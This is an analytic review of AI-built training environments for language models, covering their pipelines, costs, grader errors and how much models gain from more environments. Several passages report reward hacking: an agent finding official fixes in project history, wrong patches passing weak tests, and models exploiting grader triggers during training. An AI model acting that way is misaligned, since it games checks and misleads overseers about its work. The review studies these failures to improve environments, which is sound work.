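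The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. The models imitated about 9,000 attempts by a larger Qwen3 model in 140 of the environments, then went through reinforcement learning in the other 51. The 8-billion-weight model's score on function calling over several turns rose from 28.9 to 41.9, and reinforcement learning added the last 4.9 points. Its score also rose from 38.2 to 44.8 on the customer service benchmark Tau-Bench and from 60.0 to 72.5 on ACEBench-Agent, another test of tool use.

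These gains did not extend to every kind of tool use. Wang and colleagues, who have a competing system, tested the released 8-billion-parameter EnvScaler model on the whole function-calling benchmark. It scored 36.8, down from 53.8 before EnvScaler training. The drop came from single-turn requests, and Song, Chang and colleagues had reported only the multi-turn part. On τ²-bench, the EnvScaler model scored 39.4 and the Agent World Model one scored 33.5, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the task collections behind EnvScaler overlap with that benchmark.

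*AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, starts from the documentation of existing tools. A large Qwen3 model writes the structure of the database and the code for the tools, then constructs hard tasks by chaining tools together. The pipeline links two tools if the output of one could serve as the input of the other, and random walks along these links produce sequences of tool calls. It merges sequences and inserts reasoning steps, such as adding up the prices of several items.

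Suppose a sequence of tool calls looks up a customer's orders, finds the prices, adds them and refunds the total. The pipeline runs the sequence, saves the resulting database and writes a customer request to match. A rollout passes only if it leaves the database in the same final state. Every task therefore has at least one known sequence that reaches the target state, and a model may also reach it with different calls.

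The pipeline produced only ten environments, with 1,078 tasks. Qwen3-Thinking-30B-A3B was trained first on its own correct attempts and then with reinforcement learning. On τ²-bench, its score rose from 58.8 to 74.8 for retail, from 58.0 to 62.0 for airlines and from 26.3 to 76.3 for telecoms. On VitaBench, which covers services such as food delivery and travel, gains ranged from 1.5 to 14.5 points.

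The improvement can't all be attributed to the new environments, because Cai, Fang and colleagues also changed the reinforcement learning algorithm and let the model keep its earlier reasoning during a conversation. They also describe these benchmarks as close to the training material. The telecoms score depends heavily on which model plays the customer. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1 in that role, the score rose from 76.3 to 90.4 with no further training.

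### Machine-learning research tasks

AI systems can also build environments for practicing AI research. In the pipeline described in *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026), GPT-5 proposes a research topic, a task and a dataset. A program then searches Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data and models, for the closest matching dataset. GPT-5 also writes a simple working solution, called the baseline, and a script that scores attempts to improve on it.

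GPT-5 then tries the task itself. If the attempt crashes or returns no usable score, GPT-5 either repairs the code using the error message or rewrites it from scratch. The choice is random because repairs alone tend to preserve a flawed design and constant restarts waste useful work.

Of 1,000 topics, 86 had no suitable dataset and 359 never led to a working environment. The other 555 passed without any human checking, but passing means only that the code ran and returned a score. Cai, Saeidi and Behl therefore had GPT-5 attempt each task up to 256 times. It beat the baseline at least once on 360 tasks and never on the other 195, including 72 for which it found no valid solution. Some of those 195 may be good hard problems and others may be broken, but the counts don't distinguish between them.

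The researchers trained Qwen3 models to imitate 17,000 of GPT-5's better attempts, again without reinforcement learning. On the research benchmark MLGym, average scores rose by 5.7%, 9.1% and 5.9% for the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. On MLAgentBench, the largest model improved from 0.13 to 0.42 and the 8-billion-weight model from 0.04 to 0.22. But results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation across the 8-billion-weight model's three MLAgentBench runs was 0.21, larger than its gain.

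### Yields and costs

The table compares the pipelines. The costs cover model fees only.

| Pipeline | Starting material | Yield | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | 100 website names | 1,000 environments, 10,000 tasks | About $0.57 per environment |
| EnvScaler | Two collections of tasks | 191 environments, about 7,000 tasks | $1.02 per environment, plus $0.06 per task |
| AutoForge | Tool documentation | 10 environments, 1,078 tasks | – |
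| Scale-SWE | 6 million pull requests | 100,000 tasks | – |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Over 3,600 code projects | Over 32,000 tasks | – |
| ML-AutoResearch | 1,000 topics, public datasets | 555 tasks | – |

Both published costs are for simulated services with fairly short tasks, so we can infer little from them about the cost of using AI to build the complex software tasks for which developers sometimes pay $20,000. For the short tasks, though, building has become a minor expense. Greenblatt estimates that a leading developer spends at least $10 on compute for one task, which is more than 100 times the model fees for building an Agent World Model task.

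The number of environments is also a poor measure of how much useful training material there is. AutoForge has a hundredth as many environments as Agent World Model, yet its model gained more on τ²-bench. This shows that large gains are possible with few environments, but not that AutoForge's tasks are better, because the two experiments used different models and training methods.

### Faster environments and new environments

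AI can also speed up existing environments. The coding agent in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026) rewrites an environment to run faster while behaving the same. To check that the behavior matches, the researchers test single properties, then interactions between parts, then whole rollouts. They also train a model in one version and run it in the other. The agent uses any failures to correct the new version.

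Two of the translated environments, EmuRust and PokeJAX, had no fast version before. The researchers could compare two other translations, of the video game Pong and a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, with fast versions that people had written. The fifth environment, TCGJax, was new, and the agent built it from a specification taken from the web.

Translating an environment lets a developer run more rollouts per hour, but the tasks stay the same, so a model that has already mastered them has nothing more to learn from it. A new environment gives the model more to learn, but it may run as slowly as the old ones.

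How much a faster environment speeds up training depends on how much of the training time the environment takes. A small program that learns to play a game can choose its moves quickly, so a slow simulator may slow its training. A large language model spends much longer on its own computation. In the coding run that *Dockerless* timed, even instant grading would have shortened the cycle by only 2 to 7%.

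Environments that rely on live online services are an exception. Cai, Fang and colleagues report that agents using real search engines and similar tools spend most of their time waiting for replies. Replacing such a service with a local simulation removes that wait, so a newly built environment can sometimes bring both gains.

### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek provides the clearest evidence from a leading developer. According to Wang and colleagues, the company described a pipeline for DeepSeek-V3.2 that created thousands of executable environments for general agents, but released neither the pipeline nor the environments. The model also had coding tasks from GitHub. DeepSeek evidently considered machine-built environments good enough to train its main model. But the model's benchmark scores reflect all of its training, so they don't show how much these environments contributed.

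Researchers at other companies helped develop the published methods. AutoForge comes from Alibaba, ByteDance employees worked on Scale-SWE, and Agent World Model and ML-AutoResearch began partly as internships at Snowflake and Microsoft. The experiments used open models with at most 30 billion weights. The papers show that these companies have people who know how to automate the work, but not what share of the training environments for their commercial products were built by AI systems. Information about Anthropic and OpenAI comes mainly from the interviews and industry estimates of purchases, which don't give that share either.

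Results from small open models may not carry over to the most capable ones. A small model can improve quickly by imitating a stronger teacher, as in Scale-SWE, EnvScaler and ML-AutoResearch, but the developer of the best model has no stronger teacher to use. In all of these experiments, the builder was also more capable than the model being trained. At the frontier, a model would have to build environments for itself or for a successor that may soon surpass it.

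There is also some evidence that larger models benefit more. Song, Chang and colleagues trained three models with reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher. On multi-turn function calling, the model with 1.7 billion weights gained 2.4 points, the one with 4 billion gained 4.0 and the one with 8 billion gained 8.7. They think that larger models explore better and so find more successful strategies to learn from. Three small models are not enough to predict what would happen at the frontier. A stronger model also runs out of useful tasks sooner. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, completed 63% of the tasks in Agent World Model without training on them.

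## Whether AI can check the environments it builds

AI systems can write a simple task for a few cents, but the task is useful only if its scores are right. The savings from automation therefore depend on whether AI can also check and repair the tasks.

### What makes an environment sound

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) calls a task valid if every solution that follows the instructions passes and every other solution fails. In a training environment, the task must also be solvable with the tools the model has, and the simulation must be faithful, meaning that it behaves enough like the real software for the model's skills to carry over.

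A model can earn full marks without solving a coding task if the project's history contains the official fix. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran an AI agent 60 times on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks, with access to the history and the internet. The agent cheated in 19 runs, mostly by finding the fix in the history. It passed 65% of the time, compared with 50% after the researchers deleted the history and blocked the internet.

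Weak tests have the same effect. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the model had to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse, but the tests only covered what happened when something went wrong, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

Other graders reject correct answers. One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns pylint, a tool that analyses Python code. The official fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests require that name. The task description never mentions it, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

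Some tasks have no passing solution. Dan and colleagues found one whose container lacked a program that a test needed, so the test software skipped the test and the grader counted the skip as a failure.

An environment can also have a perfect grader and still train a model to behave wrongly. For example, the "sort by price" button might not work in a copy of a shopping website. A model can still find the cheapest item by reading every page, and training will reward it for ignoring a button that works on the real site. This is the problem with the buggy website copies that one of Barber and Denain's interviewees called useless.

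### How often human-made tasks fail

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such faults from an older benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a second review of 138 of the 500. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, as in the pylint case. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention.

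OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole set. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed. The true share could be higher, because an audit of problems that models fail will miss most of those that models pass with incorrect solutions.

A broader audit from July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. This was the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1%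 in the AI-led review.

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 (66%) of the same 731 tasks, but nearly half of those needed changes only to the files that run the grading. AI audits flagged 200 tasks in the final round, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the complaints, or about two hours per flagged task. They rejected the complaint in 45 cases.

The repaired set still had some weaknesses. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of its tasks. In 23 of them, the tests accepted a wrong patch.

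### Error rates in machine-built tasks

Liu and colleagues checked 21,099 coding tasks from three collections that researchers had assembled largely automatically: R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. In 15.3% of them, the tests didn't run or didn't distinguish the broken code from the official fix. An AI agent then examined the remaining 17,861. It wrote wrong patches and scored them with the grader that training would use. In 30% of these tasks, a plausible wrong patch earned full marks. The agent rejected 52.5% of the tasks for this or other faults in their tests, and another 5.2% because the official fix didn't solve the stated problem. That left 7,500 tasks, 36% of the original number, and the agent had rewritten the descriptions of 1,233 of those.

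This looks much worse than the hand check of Scale-SWE, in which doctoral students found 94 of 100 tasks valid. The students may have applied a looser standard, since a weak test can look fine until someone writes a wrong patch that passes it. The AI agent may also have rejected some good tasks, and the three collections may differ in quality.

The measured rate also depends on which model looks for faults. Rajan had two models attack the same 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by writing patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 58%. Both could see part of the official fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32%. Some of these patches may be harmless alternatives, but the comparison suggests that tests that are good enough for one model may not be for its successor. In *Scalable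 Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three leading models found ways to pass 22% of 1,860 command-line tasks without solving them.

A weakness matters less if models rarely use it. Rajan also examined successful attempts from public training data, where the models had been trying to solve the tasks. AI reviewers judged 6.9% of 873 attempts in one collection to be wrong fixes that the tests had accepted, compared with 5.4% and 2.3% in two other collections. No person checked these verdicts, and the share could grow during reinforcement learning.

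*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) measured how often a program wrongly marked tasks on simulated websites as solvable. The rate was 12.4% in unchecked environments and 2.3% after automated verification and repair. The 12.4% rate is close to the 12 to 14% of Agent World Model tasks that AI inspectors rated impossible.

### What useless tasks cost

A useless task still consumes compute. If 30% of tasks teach the model nothing, and each absorbs the $2,400 of compute that Mechanize estimated, the average waste is

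0.30 × $2,400 = $720 per task

That average covers all tasks, good and bad, so a check that found every useless task before training would be worth up to $720 per task examined. The table shows how this value changes as both assumptions vary.

| Share of useless tasks | Waste at $160 of compute per task | Waste at $2,400 of compute per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $16 | $240 |
| 30% | $48 | $720 |
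| 50% | $80 | $1,200 |

At $100 an hour, the 404 hours that engineers spent on SWE-bench Pro would cost about $55 for each of its 731 tasks. That is worth paying if useless tasks waste $720 on average, but not if they waste $48. Human review is also hard to expand. Reviewing a million tasks at the same pace would take about 550,000 hours, or roughly 300 people working for a year.

A developer wastes less money if it notices a useless task early. Mechanize's figure assumes five training runs at $480 each. If a task never produces a success and the developer drops it after the first run, the average waste falls from $720 to $144. But this only works for faults that make the model fail. A task with weak tests looks like a good one because the model often passes it.

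### How training copes with wrong scores

A grader makes two kinds of error. A *false positive* accepts a wrong attempt, and a *false negative* rejects a correct one. If the errors are random, their combined effect depends on a single number:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is a correct attempt's chance of passing minus a wrong attempt's chance. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, correct attempts pass 90% of the time and wrong ones 20%, so J is 0.7. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that a model learns when J is above zero, though more slowly as J shrinks. At zero the scores carry no information, and below zero training favours wrong answers. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors showed the same boundary.

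Training can therefore work despite a lot of random error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders. In one experiment, researchers reversed the scores on 40% of maths questions, which leaves J at only 0.2. The model still improved from 5% to 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% when all scores were right. But another model collapsed when 30% of the scores were wrong.

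Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, used a grader that accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python". The model's true success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

Weak tests fall in between, because they accept the same wrong program every time, but a model may never learn to look for it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model on 250 short Python tasks, once with the original tests, about three per task, and once with about 105 stricter ones. The weak tests inflated scores during training by 8.4 points, but the model trained on them did only 0.2 points worse on new tasks. Wrong programs made up a steady share of the passes from the beginning, so the model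 apparently kept making its old mistakes and didn't learn to exploit the tests.

Liu and colleagues found a larger effect on long software tasks. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on 4,889 tasks, once with the original weak tests and once with strengthened ones. The model trained with strengthened tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 training steps, while the one trained with weak tests never got above 55.5% in 350 steps, although it seemed to master more of its training tasks. The effect may be larger because longer tasks offer more ways to pass without a proper fix. But the model was also larger than Zhang's, and chance may explain part of the difference because Liu and colleagues ran most of their comparisons only once.

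Models can still learn a lot from flawed tasks. In a separate run, Liu and colleagues trained the same model on R2E-Gym tasks that they had checked only for whether they ran properly, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. Training instead on the 7,500 tasks that had passed every check raised it to 65.0%. On the original SWE-bench Pro, the model scored 38.3% after either run. The two runs differed in other settings, so the comparison is rough, but most of the improvement evidently didn't require carefully checked tasks.

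These scores may not reveal all the harm. The survey also covers an experiment in which Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models to imitate examples, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. During later reinforcement learning, two models began to hack within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. A developer may not notice this from the training scores. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. Finding them requires outside checks of whether the answers are correct.

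### Why a bad environment is hard to recognise

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt argues that AI systems do exceptionally well at software work that can be verified easily and with few resources. An AI system can write tests, run them, fix whatever fails and keep going for a very long time, so one bad decision seldom ruins the result. Developers can also train models more easily on this kind of work. He estimates that the 50% time horizon on such tasks, if they need no new ideas, is about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks.

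Greenblatt says building environments "might or might not" belong in this category, because it isn't very easy to verify that an environment is reasonable, and it is unclear how much harm results if a fairly large share of environments are quite flawed.

The first reason is that an environment includes its own tests. A program that sorts invoices can be checked by running tests on it, but when an AI system writes both a task and its tests, the two can agree and still be wrong. The most direct check would be to train a model on the environment and see whether it gets better at real work. That is expensive, and it gives one result for thousands of tasks together, not one for each.

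Developers may not need to recognise every good environment. They could have AI build far more than they need, run automated checks and discard everything that looks doubtful. If each task costs $1 to build and only 36% are kept, as in Liu and colleagues' pool, each one they keep costs about $2.80. That is still very little compared with even $160 of compute.

### What automated checks catch

Running the tests before and after the official fix, as Scale-SWE does, is cheap but can't show whether they also accept wrong patches.

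Running strong models on the tasks reveals other faults. Dan and colleagues ran four combinations of models and tools on every SWE-bench Pro task, and an AI judge reviewed the failures. This turned up 39 suspect tasks that an AI agent had missed when it read only the instructions and tests. Some faults appeared only when a capable model wrote a reasonable solution and the grader rejected it.

AI systems can also attack the grader on purpose. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers gave an AI agent a catalogue of known tricks and discarded every task it hacked. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes similar attacks, along with audits of rollouts, before and during training. Such checks are cheap. Rajan spent $14.36 on model fees, or about 29 cents per task, to attack 49 tasks three times and compare the resulting patches with the official fixes.

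AI is less dependable when it gives an opinion without running anything. Rajan had a model write new tests to block known wrong patches, and 61.9% of the tests that could be evaluated rejected the official fix. An AI judge then predicted which tests would block the wrong patches. Even after Rajan removed the tests that rejected the official fix, 38% of the judge's positive predictions that could be checked were wrong. In an earlier run without that filter, the judge reported that seven of eight tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

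But a developer can run the tests and keep only those that accept the official fix and reject the wrong patch. With this rule, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training collection. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 91.7% of the 5,351 tasks where wrong patches had passed. The reply to Greenblatt is convincing for coding tasks of this kind, because running the code exposes most of the AI system's many mistakes with little effort.

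### Tasks without a trusted answer

These results depend on an official fix, which in most of these tasks came from human developers. Environments that AI builds from scratch have no such fix to check against. In Agent World Model, GPT-5 wrote the software, the tasks and the graders, so the same misunderstanding could affect all three.

Asking other models for a second opinion is of limited help because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges together provide about as much information as two independent ones. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) describes a more thorough check, in which an AI judge inspects the environment before and after an attempt and compares its verdict with the grading program's. Disagreements show which grading programs need revision. The judge is too expensive for routine use, so training relies on the revised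 programs alone.

Solvability is easier to check, as the low error rate for checked websites shows. Faithfulness is harder because testing inside a copied website can't reveal that the real one behaves differently. Li and colleagues found well-established methods for checking correctness, but much less research on measuring faithfulness, variety and complexity.

Automated solving also works worst on tasks at the limit of what models can do. If every available model fails a task, discarding it is safe but may remove the kind of material the next model should train on. The developer of the best model has no stronger model to try, so it has to use more compute on attempts, build the task from a known solution, as AutoForge does, or pay a specialist to solve it.

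## How much models gain from more and better environments

If AI makes well-built environments cheap, developers can train on more of them, cover more kinds of work and replace tasks sooner when they become too easy. Experiments have measured the benefit of each, mostly with small open models. Variety clearly helps, although in the best published curve the gains start to shrink after about 500 environments. Models also learn more when tasks get harder as they improve.

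### Number and variety

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 environments by hand for *RLVE*, the cleanest test of environment variety. Each environment is a program that generates endless problems of one kind, such as sorting a list of numbers or solving a sudoku, and checks the answers. The model must solve the problems by reasoning, without running code.

The researchers trained four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, and the training setup was identical. They tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 environments not used in training. All four models were consistently more accurate when trained on larger sets. A single environment can supply unlimited problems, so the improvement came from more kinds of problem.

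Zeng and colleagues had also tried to get leading models to write the environments, but the results were often ambiguous or had unreliable graders. Within months, other teams were training on large AI-built collections. In *Agent-World* (April 2026), Dong, Lu and colleagues from ByteDance and Renmin University used AI agents to collect data from the web and write tools for working with it, producing 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. This project is separate from Agent World Model.

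The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 environments, and averaged each version's scores on four types of tool use. The average rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. The largest gains came from 10 to 100 environments and from 100 to 500. The score kept rising from 500 to 1,978 environments, but by less, even though the number of environments nearly quadrupled.

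The 20-point rise overstates what the environments added. It is measured from the model before this training, so it includes the effect of the training itself, which began with imitating 40,000 attempts by a stronger ByteDance model. The score on one test, web search, rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for half of the rise in the average. The paper's main text doesn't report whether every version received the same amount of training compute. If the versions with more environments received more, the gains from environments alone level off even sooner.

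The figure of 500 is unlikely to be a general limit, because it comes from one small model, one way of building environments and four tests. A developer that also wants a model to do legal, medical and engineering work would probably see gains from many more environments.

### Why a fixed set wears out

As a model improves, it passes every attempt at more and more of the tasks in a fixed set, and it stops learning from those tasks. Zeng and colleagues observed this when they trained a model with 7 billion weights on sorting and multiplication. When they used only the easiest problems, the share it could learn from eventually fell to zero. The share stayed above zero when the problems covered a very wide range of difficulty, but it was low because most of them were the wrong difficulty for the model.

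Training can start at the lowest difficulty and add a harder level whenever the model gets at least 90% of the hardest current problems right, dropping the easiest levels as the range moves up. This kept the share of useful problems higher than any fixed range did, and the model did better on unseen environments.

Choosing one good difficulty in advance is harder when there are many environments. After 400 steps of training on 256 environments together, the models had reached level 12 in some and were still at level 0 in others. A fixed range from 0 to 20 covered all these levels but gave worse results for all four models.

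A sorting problem gets harder if the list gets longer. Realistic tasks have no such setting, so changing the difficulty means rewriting the instructions, files, solution and tests together. In August 2026, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, compared ways of doing this for command-line tasks. Their method first measures how often the current model solves a task. It then chooses whether to make the task harder, easier or merely different, and whether to stay with the same skills or move to neighbouring ones. It scores each option by how close the expected pass rate, p, would be to one half:

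score = exp(−(p − 0.5)² ÷ 0.08)

For example, the model might solve a task 90% of the time. The method assumes that a harder version using the same skills would lower this to 65%, and gives that version a score of 0.75. A different task of equal difficulty would score 0.14 and an easier one 0.04, so the method selects the harder version. The 25-point drop is a rule of thumb rather than a measured result.

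The researchers compared this with three fixed recipes. They asked for a task similar to an example (few-shot prompting), a related new task (Self-Instruct), or a more complex or broader task (Evol-Instruct). They used each method to produce 100 tasks whose reference solutions passed their tests, then trained the same model, Qwen 3.5 35B, separately on each set. The first two columns give scores on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

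| Source of the 100 tasks | tb-core | tb-2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 40.0% | 23.0% | 73.4% |
| Few-shot prompting | 43.2% | 24.1% | 74.6% |
| Self-Instruct | 45.6% | 27.3% | 75.2% |
| Evol-Instruct | 46.8% | 25.6% | 75.8% |
| Envs-FORGE | 49.2% | 29.4% | 77.1% |

Most of the gain came from having 100 working tasks at all. On tb-core, the best fixed recipe added 6.8 points and Envs-FORGE added 2.4 more. The main results have no margins of error, so the 2.4-point difference may be partly due to chance. Wu and colleagues tested their method only as a whole, so its advantage might come from choosing the right difficulty for each task, or simply from being able to make tasks easier, which the fixed recipes were not designed to do. Envs-FORGE also used the most tokens to write its tasks, 2.88 million compared with 2.27 million for Self-Instruct.

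### Training the designer together with the learner

Envs-FORGE sets the difficulty before training begins. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), also from August, updates the environments throughout training. A single model alternates between designer and learner. The designer writes small Python games, each with a grader and a hint, and the learner plays them with and without the hint. Training improves the model in both roles.

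The designer earns a reward for games in which the hint makes a difference:

designer's reward = average score with the hint − average score without it

In one game about audio, the learner averaged 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without it, a difference of 0.35. The difference is zero for a game that the learner always wins or can't win even with help. In practice, this difference makes up 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on whether the learner wins about half the time, and the designer gets all of it if the success rate is between 40% and 60%.

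The games stay varied because the designer also reads passages from a collection of 15,000 maths and science documents and can look back at earlier games that had a large hint effect.

The table shows the results for the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaged over eight tests of maths, science, coding and puzzles.

| Training environments | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 50.2 |
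| Fixed set written by the same model | 51.4 |
| The hand-built *RLVE* environments | 53.0 |
| Fixed set written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE, covering two types of skill | 53.7 |
| SPADE, covering six types of skill | 58.3 |

The fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, produced only about a third of SPADE's gain. Keeping environments up to date therefore seems to matter more here than having a stronger model write them, although the GPT-5.5 set also lacked the memory of earlier games. Variety matters too, since increasing the types of skill from two to six, with everything else unchanged, raised the gain from 3.5 points to 8.1.

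All of these runs had 400 steps, but SPADE used more compute per step. It had to write the games, and for every 64 ordinary attempts at a game it made 16 more with the hint. Some of its advantage might disappear at equal compute.

SPADE's gains lasted to the end of the run, while the other versions peaked and then faded. The versions without the memory or without the documents peaked at around step 111, and the one with GPT-5.5's fixed set peaked at around step 175. During SPADE's training, the share of games that the learner won between 20% and 80% of the time rose to about a third. These are good signs, but 400 steps are too few to show whether the model would have kept improving. Liu, Yu and colleagues expect a limit, because the designer can't write environments more complex than its underlying model can express.

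Even at its best, SPADE produced about two unsuitable games for every suitable one. Without the documents, the designer wrote the same game about a rotating maze 41 times in a row. When the researchers removed both the designer's training and its memory, the average score fell to 40.5, almost ten points below the untrained model. An AI system that writes its own environments can therefore make itself worse, and even the successful version relied on outside text for new ideas.

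A slower form of the same idea showed diminishing returns. Dong and colleagues had an AI agent study the failures of their 14-billion-parameter model, write new tasks to target them, and train the model again. The first round raised the model's score on database tasks from 29.5% to 36.3%, but the second raised it only to 38.1%. On function calling, the gains were 2.5 points and then 0.9.

### How far skills carry over

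A developer needs fewer environments if training on one kind of work also improves a model's performance on other kinds. SPADE's gains extended to tests that looked nothing like its games, but they were smaller on tests less similar to the games. The model with 30 billion weights gained an average of 13 points on four sets of puzzles and 3 points on the other four tests, which covered competition maths, science and coding. When the same model designed tool-use environments instead, it gained 13.9 points on the benchmark most similar to those environments and 3.6 on the least similar.

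Training a model on one kind of task can also make it worse at others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tests one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not improve its results on every test.

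Cheng and colleagues explain this through the strategies a model uses. In one coding question, the model had to find places where two patterns occur close together. Before the maths training, Qwen compared every pair of positions in all 16 attempts. Afterwards, it used binary search, a much faster method, in 11 of 16. But across 240 questions, training reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66.

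A simplified example of their theory shows how this can help or hurt performance on new tasks. Suppose a model chooses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and only A and B work on the training problems. After enough training, the model drops C and keeps A and B in the same proportion, so it chooses A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. Its success rate then rises from 30% to 37.5% on a new task that only B can solve, but falls from 20% to zero on one that only C can solve.

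A broader set of environments protects against this, because some of them will reward C. Developers therefore can't assume that a few hundred environments in maths and coding will produce a model that is good at everything.

Building environments automatically also saves more money when skills carry over poorly from one kind of work to another. Suppose a developer wants to improve a model at 1,000 kinds of office work, and simulating each kind costs $50,000, like the simulated warehouse described earlier. If training on each simulation also improves the model at nine related kinds of work, the developer needs 100 simulations, which cost $5 million. If nothing carries over, it needs all 1,000, which cost $50 million. If automation cut the price tenfold, it would save $4.5 million in the first case and $45 million in the second.

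### How much a model can learn from one attempt

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, argues that reinforcement learning yields very little information per token. A model gets feedback on every token in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it may write 100,000 tokens to get one pass-or-fail result.

Information theory puts a limit on what a pass-or-fail result can convey. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If a model passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

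−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This equals one bit when p is one half and falls towards zero as the result becomes more predictable. The table also shows the effect of the rollout lengths Mechanize used in its cost estimate.

| Pass rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per million tokens, at 100,000 tokens per attempt | Bits per million tokens, at 500,000 tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 10 | 2 |
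| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 2% or 98% | 0.14 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 0% or 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Better environments help by moving the model's pass rate towards 50%. Raising it from 2% to 50% gives about seven times as much information per attempt. But a single pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit, whatever the difficulty, and longer tasks spread that bit over more tokens.

One reply is that some bits are more useful than others. Many of the bits in pre-training concern details such as which of two synonyms an author chose, while the result of an attempt shows whether the model did the task. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became much better at reasoning with about 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, only 3.75% of its pre-training compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

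Cheng and colleagues' findings suggest why a few bits of information can have a large effect. If training mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has, it requires little information. Picking one of eight strategies, for example, takes three bits. Ord's argument is stronger when a model must learn something it almost never does, because nearly every attempt fails and provides almost no information.

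Graders can also return more than one bit per attempt. A grader with four equally likely scores conveys two bits, and one that scores each stage of a long task can convey more. During SPADE's training, the average number of different scores a game could give rose from 3.7 to 5.8. AI could help write more detailed graders, but each additional check is another opportunity for reward hacking.

### A higher ceiling or a faster climb

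When a model trains for longer on the same tasks, its score usually rises quickly and then levels off. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying this pattern and describe it with an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling and C is the compute used so far. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the paper's largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

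Better environments could improve this curve by reducing the compute needed to reach a given score or by raising the ceiling. The table compares these improvements using invented numbers. The original curve starts at 21%, has a ceiling of 61% and reaches half its gain after 2,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. The second row halves the compute needed to reach any given score, and the third raises the ceiling to 71%.

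| | 2,000 GPU-hours | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original curve | 41% | 53% | 59% | 60% |
| Twice as fast | 48% | 57% | 60% | 61% |
| Higher ceiling | 46% | 61% | 68% | 70% |

Doubling the speed has the same effect as doubling the compute used for reinforcement learning. It adds seven points early on but less than one at 128,000 GPU-hours, because by then the model has almost nothing left to gain from those tasks. The higher ceiling adds ten points at that stage.

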